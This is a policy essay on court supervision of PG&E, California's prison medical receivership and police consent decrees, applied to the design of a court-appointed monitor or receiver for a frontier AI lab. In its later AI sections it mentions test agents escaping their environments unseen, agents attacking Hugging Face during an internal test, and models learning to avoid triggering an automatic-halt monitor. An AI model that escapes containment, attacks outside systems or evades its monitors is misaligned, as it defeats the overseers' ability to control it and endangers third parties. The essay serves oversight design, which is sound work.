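In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and injuring 58. In August 2016 a jury convicted the company of five counts of knowingly violating pipeline safety standards and one count of obstructing the investigation. Judge Thelton Henderson, who had earlier put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver, imposed the maximum fine, $3 million, and the maximum probation, five years from January 2017. He also appointed a monitor. After Henderson retired, the case went to Judge William Alsup, who recounts these events in *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

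In October 2017 PG&E's power lines started 17 of the 21 major fires in California's wine country, and those 17 killed 22 people. The court, the prosecutors and PG&E then agreed that the monitor, who had been watching the gas business, would also watch the electricity network. In November 2018 a worn hook on a transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter.

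A California utility must pay for a fire its equipment starts even if it acted reasonably, as Firehouse's *California's System of Handling Wildfire Liability will Raise Electric Bills* (2026) explains. By January 2019, PG&E's debt was rated junk and its possible liability had reached $30 billion, according to Power Magazine. The company filed for bankruptcy that month and emerged on 1 July 2020, having agreed to pay $25.5 billion to settle fire claims, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. It kept supplying power throughout. American bankruptcy law normally leaves managers in charge while they negotiate with creditors, and the bankruptcy judge left wildfire safety largely to Alsup and to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator.

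Geisha Williams resigned as chief executive two weeks before PG&E's bankruptcy filing. Bill Johnson, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, took over in May 2019 and retired when the bankruptcy ended. An interim chief executive served until January 2021, when Patti Poppe, who still runs the company, arrived from a Michigan utility. Most of the directors left in 2019, and most of the new board left in 2020.

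Alsup ordered none of these changes. Investors wanted directors they trusted, and the governor and the CPUC, whose approval PG&E needed for its reorganisation, pressed for a board with more safety experience. PG&E is therefore evidence about replacing leaders under financial and political pressure during court supervision, which is a little different from a judge dismissing them.

### What the judge could order

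A judge can add conditions to a company's probation to protect the public and rehabilitate the offender. Alsup first tried to use this power to its limit. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order to Show Cause* (2019), he set a target of zero fires that year and proposed that PG&E reinspect its entire grid before the summer and remove or trim every tree that could fall on a line in high wind. An engineer would have to certify under oath how much wind each section could withstand. If stronger wind was coming, PG&E would have to cut the power, regardless of inconvenience to customers or its own revenue.

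PG&E replied that this would cost up to $150 billion and require more than 650,000 full-time workers to remove over 100 million trees, according to Fortune (2019). The company had an incentive to give a high estimate, but even a tenth of that sum would have been about half of what it expected to owe for the fires of 2017 and 2018. In the same filing, *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2019), PG&E did not object to more reporting or a larger role for the monitor. Companies will usually accept closer observation if the alternative is a judge deciding how they operate.

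Alsup narrowed his plan that March and imposed five conditions in April. PG&E had to obey existing tree-clearing laws, meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, keep accurate records, allow the monitor to make unannounced inspections, and pay for enough workers. It could pay no dividends until it complied with the tree-clearing laws. Alsup pointed out that PG&E had paid shareholders almost $2 billion over 2016 and 2017 while leaving standing thousands of trees it knew were hazardous (Reorg, 2019). The ban cost shareholders little, because PG&E had already suspended its dividend in December 2017 and did not resume it until 2023, after probation ended.

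The first condition only required PG&E to obey laws that already applied to it. A year later, 22,000 trees that the company had marked as hazardous had still not been dealt with, and Alsup estimated that catching up would take close to a decade. He could have punished the violation, but a fine would have taken money that he wanted the bankrupt company to spend on trees.

In April 2020 Alsup went further and ordered PG&E to hire its own inspectors to check the contractors' work. Courthouse News reported that in August he accepted much weaker terms, which PG&E, the prosecutors and the monitor had proposed together. PG&E eventually had to hire at least thirty vegetation inspectors, and Alsup later wrote that he regretted not requiring more.

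The judge also ran out of time. Some victims asked him to extend the probation, but the closest precedent seemed to forbid a term longer than five years, and prosecutors did not ask for one.

### The monitor and the paperwork

The monitor's most useful work was inspecting power lines in the field. In 2019 his team walked more than 550 miles of line in the most fire-prone areas. On stretches that PG&E's contractors had just given an "enhanced" inspection, the team found 3,280 risky trees that the contractors had missed. Fifteen of the problems were urgent enough to endanger lives or risk serious damage, and PG&E fixed them once it knew. In ten cases, PG&E's records wrongly showed that crews had dealt with a tree.

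Inspections of the steel towers were no more reliable, and Alsup called the inspection reports "a mere courtroom prop". Climbers had examined the Camp Fire line days before the hook broke and reported no worn hooks. Inspectors who went back after the fire found 32 hooks that needed immediate replacement. In 2019 inspectors checked a tower in Sonoma County by climbing it, flying a drone and using binoculars, but they missed the cable that later came loose and, according to investigators, started the Kincade Fire.

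An AI lab's paperwork could mislead a judge in the same way. A form may record that a model passed a dangerous-capability test, even though the testers gave it too little time or a badly written prompt. A monitor who only read the forms would report full compliance. Repeating a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model would give the monitor a good chance of discovering the flawed tests.

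### Trees, blackouts and the regulator

Alsup recognized the value of power shutoffs before PG&E did. In early 2019 he urged the company to turn off dangerous lines before windstorms, but did not order it to. PG&E resisted, then carried out eight shutoffs that year. Crews later found 365 trees and limbs on the dead lines, and by PG&E's count 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. That season, fires from the company's distribution lines (the low lines on wooden poles that serve streets and houses) killed no one and burned no homes.

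After customers complained, PG&E relaxed its shutoff criteria to leave more lines on. In September 2020 a tree fell on a live line in Shasta County during a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. PG&E may have marked that tree for removal in 2018. Its method for deciding which lines to shut off was based on wind, terrain and moisture, but not on the number of hazardous trees still standing beside a line, according to Courthouse News.

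Alsup proposed that PG&E take those trees into account. The company offered a compromise based on the 30% of trees most likely to hit a line, and its lawyer told him it "believes this is the right approach". State officials disagreed. The director of emergency services, Mark Ghilarducci, called blackouts a "tool of last resort", and the CPUC warned that the change went beyond what its safety experts had examined, as Courthouse News reported. Blackouts may also kill people, because they can stop medical devices and emergency communications, but investigators can seldom trace such deaths to the utility. RCRC, an association of rural counties, reported that the agencies feared shutoffs would roughly double.

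Much of the disagreement was about numbers that only PG&E could produce. It had given the agencies an internal study suggesting that Judge Alsup's proposal would have increased blackouts by 55% over ten years, although it had no shutoff programme for most of that period. Alsup demanded a comparison with actual shutoffs. According to Courthouse News, the new estimates showed that the proposal would have reduced the number of shutoffs from eight to five in 2019 and left it unchanged in 2020. But customers would have spent 29% more hours without power in 2019 and 21% more in 2020, which a judge who looked only at the number of shutoffs would have missed.

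In the end Alsup recommended the change instead of ordering it, partly out of deference to the agencies. He also worried that an order would give PG&E a "get-out-of-jail-free" card, because after the next fire it could tell a jury that it had done what a federal judge required. Even so, the CPUC's executive director wrote to PG&E in June 2021 with concerns about its plan to follow the recommendation, according to a CPUC document.

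The judge had seen the ruins of Paradise and was supervising an offender whose fires had killed people, while the CPUC was responsible for the whole electricity service, including for people who needed power during a windstorm. Neither had enough independent data to settle the question, and PG&E could describe the consequences differently to each. The commission was also investigating how PG&E carried out its 2021 shutoffs, a matter that staff later proposed to settle in the CPUC's *Resolution SED-12* (2024). PG&E could therefore be faulted both for leaving a line on and for how it turned one off.

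### Fires during probation and afterwards

In *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), Alsup wrote, "I must acknowledge failure." He counted at least 31 wildfires, 23,956 burned structures and 113 deaths during the five years of probation. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* gives 111 deaths, which is also the total for the 2017 fires, the Camp Fire and the Zogg Fire. Alsup thought PG&E was still at least seven years from catching up on its tree work, and he suggested splitting it into at least two utilities, with one serving the areas of greatest fire danger. *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022) explains that PG&E still received a state safety certificate around the same time because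 it had met the statutory requirements.

The death toll is a poor measure of whether supervision worked, because one fire in the second year caused three-quarters of the deaths. If the hook had broken on a calm, wet day, probation would have looked far more successful, even though PG&E would have been just as careless. Ignitions are more informative because they are so numerous. PG&E recorded 4,266 between 2015 and 2023, and only 4.5% grew beyond ten acres.

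The largest change in those figures followed the Dixie Fire of July 2021, the second largest in California's history. It began when a tree fell on a remote line and blew two of its three fuses, but current kept flowing through the third wire. PG&E knew early that morning that two customers had lost power, but its worker reached the tree almost ten hours later and found it burning. The only other customer on that line was a railway with battery backup, so PG&E could have switched the line off without inconveniencing anyone.

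While the fire was still burning, PG&E announced that it would make the protective devices on its power lines more sensitive whenever fire danger was high. With these "fast-trip" settings, the devices cut power within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault, such as a branch touching a wire. In 2021, PG&E tried the settings on 45% of its distribution lines in high-risk areas, and it reported 80% fewer ignitions there than the average for the previous three years (company release in Mammoth Times, 2022). It extended them to the rest of its lines in those areas in 2022. In a later release carried by Crossings TV, PG&E reported a reduction of more than 72% for 2024.

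Independent researchers reached a similar figure. Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, trained a model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019 to estimate each line's daily risk of starting a fire from the weather, the terrain and the line's characteristics. They then compared lines and days with similar predicted risk but different precautions.

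| Source | Comparison | Fall in ignitions |
|---|---|---|
| Mammoth Times | Lines with fast-trip settings in 2021, against the previous three years | 80% |
| Warner and colleagues | Tree-caused ignitions on high-risk days, with and without fast-trip settings | 82% (range 67% to 90%) |
| Warner and colleagues | The same, with and without extra tree clearance | 48% (range 3% to 73%) |
| Crossings TV | Lines with fast-trip settings switched on in 2024, against 2018 to 2020 | over 72% |

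The number of ignitions has stayed low. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) counts 57 reportable ignitions in high-threat districts in 2025, the fewest since records began in 2015. That is about 58% below the 2019 to 2021 average, which works out to around 136 a year. One of the 57 fires reached ten acres, compared with 11 in 2024 and 4 in 2023.

Customers lose power as a result. An outage on a line with the new settings lasted 137 minutes on average in 2025, because a worker usually has to check the line before switching it back on. The Paso Robles Daily News' *PG&E’s new safety measure has led to 50-percent decrease in potential ignitions* reported that some customers had longer and more frequent outages when PG&E introduced the settings. By 2024, more than half of the 1.8 million customers covered had no outages while the settings were on. The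 state's wildfire safety office, Energy Safety (2024), has required PG&E to evaluate whether the settings create dangers of their own.

PG&E also still shuts off power deliberately before storms. It did so four times in 2025, and in October 2026 it warned of more shutoffs that could affect over two dozen counties (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E warns of more shutoffs as fire conditions continue threatening California grid*).

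### What caused the improvement

Good weather does not explain the drop in PG&E's ignitions. In October 2025 Poppe told investors that the state had seen its second-highest number of fires over ten acres since 2017, yet PG&E's ignitions were down by more than 35% from the year before, according to MarketBeat's *Pacific Gas & Electric Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Warner and colleagues, who account for daily weather, estimate that trees touching lines would have started 4.5 times as many fires in 2022 and 2023 without PG&E's precautions. They attribute about 80% of the reduction to the fast-trip settings. Weather affects how far a fire spreads much more than whether one starts, which is probably why the number of larger fires jumped in 2024.

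By 2022 every line in the high-threat districts had the settings, so the researchers had to estimate their effect by comparing high-risk days before and after the change. If PG&E's crews also became more careful in 2022, the 82% would include some of that improvement. PG&E itself credits the settings and the shutoffs, although it would have reason to prefer burying lines, a far more expensive programme on which the CPUC lets it earn a return.

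The court concentrated on trees and so missed the measure that worked best, the settings that cut power faster. Extra clearance does seem to reduce ignitions, but the researchers found it much less cost-effective than the settings, and also less cost-effective than burying lines. Alsup's 2019 proposal covered branches, slack wires, weak poles and worn fuses in great detail, but not whether existing devices could cut the power faster. In his final comments, he wrote that this safeguard would have prevented the Dixie Fire and asked why PG&E hadn't adopted it earlier, a question the court and the monitor could have put to the company in 2019.

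The monitor found urgent hazards and showed that PG&E's records were unreliable, but there is no sign that he had any role in the settings. In his final report, in November 2021, he was still warning about the company's wildfire work.

The CPUC had more power than the monitor and used it unevenly. Utility Dive reported that it had been investigating PG&E's safety culture since 2015, two years before the wine country fires. It opened another case about those fires with its *Order Instituting Investigation and Order to Show Cause* (2019). When it approved the reorganisation in 2020, it created escalating penalties that could end with PG&E losing its licence. It took the first step in April 2021 because the company had not prioritised its most dangerous lines when clearing vegetation. PG&E introduced the new settings three months later, but after the Dixie Fire it might well have done so even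 without the CPUC's action.

Fear of liability probably did more than the criminal probation to make PG&E adopt safety measures. It had failed to prevent the Camp Fire, even though the 2017 fires had already exposed PG&E to enormous claims, but after the bankruptcy everyone at the company knew that one bad season could destroy it. California's two other large electric utilities faced the same liability law but no criminal probation, and they adopted preventive shutoffs and faster settings too. San Diego's began shutoffs years before PG&E did. That suggests PG&E would eventually have adopted the same measures without Alsup, although his pressure may well have brought the 2019 shutoffs forward.

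Liability also makes safety harder to finance. Poppe said in October 2026 that PG&E's credit rating was "a major issue that must be solved", and Fitch had lowered its outlook for the company the month before (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*).

The evidence for replacing leaders is mixed. PG&E loosened its shutoff criteria under leaders who had arrived after the Camp Fire. The Zogg Fire came about three months after the second new board took office, and the Dixie Fire came six months after Poppe became chief executive. The new leaders inherited the same contractors, backlog and unreliable records. But Poppe's team introduced the settings within weeks of the Dixie Fire and extended them across the high-risk areas despite thousands of complaints about outages, which earlier managers might not have done. At most, PG&E's history suggests that a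 new chief executive can speed up the adoption of a good idea once someone has found it. It gives no reason to expect fewer accidents in the first year or two after leaders are replaced.

### Counting near misses at a lab

PG&E could learn from thousands of small ignitions because the CPUC defined which ignitions counted and required utilities to report them. A frontier lab has few disasters to count, so small numbers could easily mislead a judge. Suppose a lab has three serious incidents in the year before an order and one in the year after. Even if the underlying rate stayed at three a year, there would be about a 20% chance of seeing one or none.

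Near misses would give a judge more data. A count as large as OpenAI's 80 or more escapes can show a real trend if someone outside the company defines what counts as an escape and the count is adjusted for how much testing the lab does. A lab with 80 escapes in 20,000 test runs one year and 60 in 10,000 the next has a lower total, but its rate has risen by half. Escapes are also harder to count than fires, because anyone can see smoke, while an agent may get out of its test environment without leaving an obvious trace.

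A court could require OpenAI to use a monitor that automatically halts an agent at the first sign of trouble, which is the closest equivalent to a fast-trip setting. PG&E's experience supports this approach, because the settings did not require the company to find every dangerous tree first or wait for a worker to reach the scene. In return, PG&E accepted many needless interruptions. A judge could ask a lab to accept the same tradeoff, with a limit on how long a halted test may wait for someone to review it.

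But a model might learn to avoid alerting its monitor, whereas a tree can't learn to avoid tripping a circuit breaker. The settings PG&E introduced in 2021 still worked in 2025 on much the same wires, while a lab would have to retest its automatic halt with each new model, perhaps every few months. A five-year plan to work through a backlog was reasonable for trees but would be useless for a lab.

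A judge supervising a lab would also have no equivalent of the CPUC, because no American agency has the staff or authority to direct a lab's tests as the CPUC directs a utility. This would mean less conflict over technical orders, but also no regulator to correct a judge who focused on the wrong problem. The order could make up for some of this by having independent engineers propose alternatives before the judge chose a measure, and by requiring the lab to give the court and any government testing body the same data.

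Bankruptcy would be much more dangerous for a lab than it was for PG&E. Households in San Francisco could not easily switch to another power company, so PG&E's revenue continued while it negotiated. A lab's customers and researchers can move to a competitor in days. Federal law generally stops a supplier from cancelling a contract just because its customer has filed for bankruptcy. This would give OpenAI some protection from the termination clause in its CoreWeave agreement, but it would still have to pay for its chips each month.

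## The receivership over medical care in California's prisons

PG&E's managers kept running the company throughout its probation, and the judge overseeing the probation could only press them to run it better. Thelton Henderson, the judge who had sentenced PG&E, went much further in an earlier case. In 2006 he took medical care in California's prisons away from the state's corrections department and gave it to a receiver, while the department kept control of everything else, including the guards and the cells. The case's name has changed with the governor, from *Plata v. Schwarzenegger* to *Brown v. Plata* and now *Plata v. Newsom*. The case is the closest precedent for a court that wanted to take over a lab's safety work and leave the rest of the company alone.

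### Three years of broken orders

Prisoners sued in 2001, and the state settled in June 2002 with a consent decree. Seven prisons were to adopt new medical policies in 2003, and five more each year after that. In 2004, after experts advising the court had found many prison doctors seriously deficient, the state agreed to a second order on doctors' competence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Appointment of Receiver* (2005) report that no prison had put the policies into practice by mid-2005.

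State officials admitted this, and Henderson did not accuse them of bad faith. The people responsible for medical care had too little power to fix it. Many prison doctors and nurses thought of the warden as their real boss, and guards often failed to bring patients to appointments. Four-fifths of the senior management posts in the health division were vacant. Raising pay meant negotiating with other state agencies and the unions, and getting money for a new project took 14 months to two years. The department's undersecretary testified that providing medical care "never will be the business of the Department of Corrections".

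Henderson invited the state to draft orders that would exempt it from its own rules, but the state submitted none. He then considered other ways to force compliance. Punishing officials for contempt would not make them capable of running a health system, and withholding state funds would take money from patients. A special master, who supervises compliance for the court, would only repeat instructions that the department had said it could not follow. Closing prisons or releasing prisoners would be more drastic than appointing a receiver.

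The legal test the judge applied gives most weight to whether people face grave and immediate harm and whether milder measures have failed or would fail. A plaintiff seeking a receiver for a lab would probably have to meet a similar test. One dangerous incident would not be enough if the lab had never broken a court order.

### One needless death a week

Henderson found that a prisoner died needlessly every six to seven days, or 52 to 61 times a year, and the state did not dispute this finding. The figure came from one of the court's experts, who estimated one or two preventable deaths a year at each of the 33 prisons, or 33 to 66 in total.

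Case reviews pointed to the upper end of that range. Three doctors examined about 193 deaths, mostly from August 2003 to August 2004, and the court's experts judged 34 of them (18%) serious and probably preventable. About one prisoner died each day, so the same proportion over a year would be about 64 deaths. The cases came from a backlog, not a random sample, so the true number could have been lower. But the department sent the 34 files to doctors at the University of California, San Diego, who found serious errors contributing to death in 20 of the first 23 they reviewed.

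### The receiver's powers

Henderson chose Robert Sillen, who had run public hospitals in Santa Clara County. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Receiver* (2006) suspended the corrections secretary's authority over medical care and transferred it to Sillen, with these powers:

- He could hire, fire, discipline and transfer medical staff, create or abolish posts, and renegotiate union contracts.
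- He set the annual medical budget, and the state had to pay for whatever he decided, as well as for his own office.
- He could see any record, visit any prison without notice, and interview staff and prisoners in private.
- If a state law or contract clearly blocked him and he had no adequate alternative, he could ask the judge to waive it.

Anyone who obstructed the receiver risked contempt of court. He had to report to the judge every two months on his progress against published measures, and have his office's accounts independently audited each year.

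The power to seek waivers soon proved useful. Prison nurses earned 20 to 40% less than private-sector nurses. Henderson let Sillen raise medical salaries in October 2006, and in June 2007 he relaxed the bidding rules for a set of projects, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Plata v. Newsom*. Filling every post at the new rates would have cost about $24 million in the first year. The state had been paying an average of $67 an hour for temporary nurses, compared with $49, including benefits, for its own.

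### What changed

Preventable deaths did not fall at first. The receivership published an annual analysis by a doctor, Kent Imai, of the prisons' death reviews. It lists 66 preventable or possibly preventable deaths in 2006 and 68 in 2007. The number was 46 in 2009, about a third lower than in 2007. Most of these deaths were only "possibly" preventable, a category on which doctors can disagree. But the prisons were still nearly as crowded as before, so the receivership probably deserves much of the credit for the fall.

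The receivership is harder to credit for what happened later, because the number of prisoners also fell. Sillen had no power over how many people the state locked up. In 2009 a panel of three federal judges found that crowding was the main cause of the poor care, and in 2011 the Supreme Court upheld the panel's order to reduce the population. The prisons now hold about 86,000 people, down from about 160,000 in 2006, according to *Plata v. Newsom*, a case history by the Prison Law Office, which represents the prisoners.

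Spending rose anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Names Receiver to Fix Prison Health System* described a $1.2 billion system with 168,000 prisoners, or about $7,100 per prisoner. At a hearing in April 2026, a state senator put medical and mental health care at over $4 billion (CalMatters, 2026), which is more than $46,000 per prisoner. Overall prices rose by roughly two-thirds over those years. The later figure also includes mental health care, which the earlier one may not, and today's prisoners are older. Even so, the increase would disappoint anyone who, like Henderson, expected a receiver to save money by ending waste.

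Higher pay did not fill the permanent jobs either. In 2005 more than 15% of doctors' posts were vacant, and Henderson thought the prisons needed about 150 more competent doctors. *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* (Kelso, 2026) shows that 15 of 31 prisons had still filled less than three-quarters of their permanent posts for doctors and similar staff. With video consultations and contract staff, 22 of the 31 had at least 90% of the cover they needed.

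The return to state control has been slow, and the receivership is now more than 20 years old. In 2015 the court told the receiver to start considering which prisons the state could take back, one at a time. By June 2026 the state had regained control of medical care at 31 prisons, three of which it has since closed, and the receiver still controlled it at three others. These numbers were the same in October. The receiver also keeps authority over statewide medical matters.

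The return of a prison from receivership does not necessarily mean that its medical care is good. In March 2026, the receiver handed back the California Health Care Facility, which treats some of the sickest prisoners. A month later, the Office of the Inspector General's *California Health Care Facility Cycle 7 Medical Inspection Report* (2026) gave it overall ratings of "inadequate". The inspection covered care from the second half of 2024, so care may have improved before the handover. A judge deciding whether to return control of a lab's safety work would need much more recent evidence.

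### A new receiver and a fight over money

Sillen lasted less than two years. He exposed many of the system's failures but fought publicly with state officials whose help he needed. In January 2008 Henderson replaced him with J. Clark Kelso, a law professor who had worked in state government. Henderson said the next phase required a more collaborative leader. He could make the change quickly because the court could dismiss the receiver at will.

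Kelso asked for about $8 billion, mainly to build facilities for up to 10,000 sick and mentally ill prisoners. When the legislature would not provide the money, he asked Henderson to hold the governor and the state controller in contempt. The California Attorney General's Office opposed the request in its *Redacted Opposition to Motion for Order Adjudging Defendants in Contempt* (2008). Henderson ordered a first payment of $250 million, but an appeals court put that order on hold. In 2009 the state tried and failed to end the receivership. Kelso eventually settled for a much smaller building programme.

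The order required the state to pay all the receiver's costs but did not say how much he could spend. His own office costs relatively little, about $828,000 for the first four months of 2026. The disagreement was over billions of dollars for buildings when California was short of money and the voters who would pay had little sympathy for prisoners. Legislators could reasonably object that nobody had elected Kelso. A receiver at a lab would face the same objection from investors, who could refuse to invest.

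### Mental health care, Arizona and Rikers Island

Judges have recently turned to this remedy again. In a separate case over mental health care in California's prisons, the state had accumulated more than $95 million in fines for understaffing by 2025, according to Independent Voter News. Vacancies had risen since 2019 despite pay increases. Colette Peters, a former head of the federal prison system, became receiver in September 2025, and the *SCC CQIT Audit Report* (2026) shows that she was still testing ways to measure compliance at about two dozen prisons. In Arizona, a judge ordered prison medical care into receivership in February 2026, according to Clarke (2026), in *Federal Court Places Medical Care in Arizona Prisons Under Receivership*. New York's jails on Rikers Island have had a monitor for more than ten years, and in January 2026 the judge added a "remediation manager", Nicholas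 Deml, with many of a receiver's powers. The Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), filed on 30 September, found that constitutional violations persisted and might have worsened in some cases. By late November the monitor was calling the pace of reform "glacial", according to Kost (2026), in *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds*.

### A receiver for a lab's safety work

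Suppose a court has twice ordered a lab to monitor its test agents, and the lab has failed both times. The judge leaves the chief executive in charge of research, products and fundraising, and appoints a receiver for safety work alone. The receiver would need four powers.

The receiver would hire, pay and manage the people who test models for dangerous abilities, contain the models during tests and monitor what the models do. The order would have to name the teams, because a lab may have no separate safety department to hand over. OpenAI, for example, merged safety with research in July 2026. Alignment researchers might do better to stay with the people who train the models, as long as the receiver protected the alignment budget. Staff paid in the lab's shares gain from an early launch, so the receiver should be able to offer cash instead. If each person cost $1 million a year, a staff of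 200 would cost $200 million a year, about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

The order should guarantee the receiver a percentage of the chip time the lab uses each quarter. A fixed amount would shrink as a share of the total as the lab grew. This happened with OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had already secured. Testers need far more chip time in the weeks before a launch than afterwards, so the receiver should be able to save unused time. Kelso had to go back to court for resources, and setting the percentage in advance would spare the lab's receiver from doing the same.

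An order that set only a percentage would leave the receiver with the problem that crowding caused in the prisons. If the managers doubled the number of releases, each model would get half as much testing, even though the receiver's share had not changed. The order should also set a minimum amount of testing for each model.

**Access to unreleased models.** Sillen's right to see everything and interview anyone in private would work well at a lab. It should cover models that are still in training or that only employees use, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Managers can undermine access without refusing it, as happened at Rikers. *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the jail commissioner's chief of staff told senior staff to send a deputy commissioner minutes of every conversation with the court's teams. The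 monitor learned of this from an anonymous tip, and the department suspended the instruction after a day. A lab could secretly log its employees' messages to a receiver, so the court's order should forbid such logging.

Prison doctors still depend on the corrections department to bring them patients, and in spring 2026, 104 of the department's 864 medical transport vehicles were out of service. To avoid depending on the product teams in the same way, a receiver at an AI lab would also need engineers who could load and run a model without those teams' help.

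The receiver could delay a model's release for up to 30 days by giving written reasons. A longer delay would need the judge's approval after a hearing held within those 30 days. The same power should apply to large internal tests, with an exception for urgent security fixes. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, a 30-day delay would put the lab's public models a little over 1 point behind. Even if the receiver delayed every model, the gap would stay at about a month as long as training continued during the delays.

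The lab could still lose customers from a month's delay if its closest rival is level with it. The receiver might also be too cautious, because people would blame the receiver for a disaster but would seldom notice a needless delay. To counter this, the judge could ask for a report on what the testers found during each delay, and shorten the limit if they rarely found anything.

### What the receiver would lack

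Medicine has professional standards that a judge can apply. The consent decree held prison doctors to the standard that California law sets for any licensed doctor, and outside doctors could read a dead patient's file and largely agree on what had gone wrong. Testers of frontier models still have no such standard, and a lab may have no deaths to review. A lab's receiver would therefore find it easier to justify stopping a launch because a required test had not been run than because its result was worrying.

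Some good prison doctors and nurses left because of conflicts with guards. But Sillen could recruit from the tens of thousands of doctors in California, and those who left did not help a competing prison system. A lab's receiver would hire from a few hundred specialists, nearly all of whom could get an offer from a rival. If ten experienced testers resigned in protest at the takeover, the receiver might be unable to judge the next model at all.

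The prisons also could not lose their patients or go out of business. California had to keep paying for them, even when legislators objected to the cost. A lab under a receiver could lose customers and investors, and then the guaranteed share of its compute would support less testing. Suppliers might also invoke receivership clauses like CoreWeave's. An injunction that gave a receiver's powers to a "safety administrator" might avoid triggering the clause, though a supplier could argue that the title made no difference.

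Sillen started with unusual goodwill, since the state did not oppose a receiver and the medical staff's unions supported one. A lab's directors would almost certainly appeal, and employees might treat the receiver as an intruder. The judge could reduce the hostility by letting the lab propose candidates and choosing someone its testers respected.

Speed is perhaps the most serious difficulty. Sillen had up to 210 days just to write a plan, and the deaths took about three years to fall. In 210 days, a lab that releases four models a year would release two. But the lab's receiver would manage a few hundred people in a handful of offices, instead of thousands in 33 prisons, and could start by switching on monitoring the lab already had.

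The court should also specify in its order how the receivership would end. The lab could regain one duty at a time, perhaps starting with monitoring after six months of successful surprise checks. It could regain control over releases last. Inspections should continue afterwards. An earlier lawsuit had improved medical care at San Quentin prison in the 1980s, but the state let the improvements lapse, and when Henderson visited two decades later, the main examination room had no sink.

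## Court-supervised reform of American police departments

AT&T, PG&E and California's prison system were each one of a kind, so nobody can say with much confidence how they would have fared without court supervision. Police departments allow a better comparison, because the United States has thousands and federal judges have supervised only a few dozen. Between 1994 and early 2017, the Justice Department investigated 69 police agencies and reached reform agreements with 40, according to a review by the criminologist Samuel Walker. Courts could enforce about half of those agreements.

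### How a police consent decree works

In 1994 Congress allowed the Justice Department to sue police agencies that routinely violate people's rights. *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell, 2025) describes how this process worked in Seattle. In August 2010 a Seattle police officer stopped his car and, about five seconds later, shot and killed John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver. Community groups asked for an investigation, which the Justice Department announced in March 2011. Its investigators reviewed policies, training and records, and concluded that December that Seattle's police had a practice of using excessive force. The two sides negotiated a consent decree, which took effect in July 2012.

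The decree required Seattle to rewrite its rules on stops, weapons and force, to retrain officers, and to set up a community commission. The judge also appointed a monitor. Police monitors usually turn a decree into a list of tasks and test each one by sampling files. In Oakland, for example, the police had to finish 85% of their investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days. The judge releases a department from the decree once it has met the terms and, often, kept to them for a year or two.

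### Deaths and lawsuits

Official statistics miss about half of the people American police kill. In *Going Local*, Goh (2020) therefore used Fatal Encounters, an independent database built from news reports, public records and volunteers' research. The study covers more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had undergone some kind of federal intervention.

| Federal action | Change in deaths |
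|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
| Letter of non-binding recommendations | 85% more |

Some of the improvement may be luck. Suppose a department's officers kill 10 people in an average year, and the Justice Department investigates after a year in which they kill 14. If the next year is average, deaths will fall by 29% even if the investigation had no effect. Goh's 17 years of data reduce this problem but probably don't eliminate it.

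Goh suggests that departments may have treated a letter as a minor reprimand. That could explain why they failed to improve, but not why deaths nearly doubled. With only 36 departments across all the types of intervention, a few bad years could have had a large effect on the results. The difference between decrees with and without monitors is more believable, because a department has less reason to change if nobody checks. That difference supports adding a monitor to any injunction against a frontier lab.

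*Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), by Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall, tracked civil rights suits in 23 jurisdictions where the Justice Department had intervened and found signs of a modest fall in suits. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the study also found that the benefit may not last. Lawsuits are an indirect measure of misconduct, and a damning federal report can encourage victims to sue, which would hide some of the improvement.

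### Crime after a notorious incident

Critics of consent decrees argue that officers under scrutiny do less police work, and that crime rises as a result. The best-known evidence is *Policing the Police* (2020), in which the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer measured crime after federal and state investigations. Homicide and total crime fell on average after investigations that did not follow a notorious incident. But crime rose after investigations in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Riverside and Ferguson, where killings or deaths in custody had caused widespread anger. Devi and Fryer estimate that these five investigations caused almost 900 extra homicides and almost 34,000 extra serious crimes.

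They think the cause was a sudden drop in police activity. An officer who stops a suspicious car might prevent a shooting, but will probably never know it. If the stop goes badly, a video of it could end the officer's career. When an investigation begins in a city where residents are already furious, each stop becomes riskier for the officer but no more rewarding. Officers can protect themselves by answering emergency calls and initiating little else. In Chicago, contacts between police and the public fell by almost 90% in the month after the Justice Department announced its investigation.

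Two other economists, Bocar Ba and Roman Rivera, whose work Campbell discusses, argue that studies like this one confuse the effect of oversight with that of public outrage. In Baltimore, Freddie Gray died from injuries suffered in police custody in April 2015, riots followed, and the investigation opened in early May. Any of these events could have changed how officers and criminals behaved. When Ba and Rivera studied increases in oversight that caused no outrage, they found less misconduct and no change in crime or the amount of policing.

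From 1 January 2016, less than a month after the investigation began, an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union required Chicago police to fill in a much longer form for every stop. Some of the fall in stops was probably a reaction to the paperwork rather than to the investigation.

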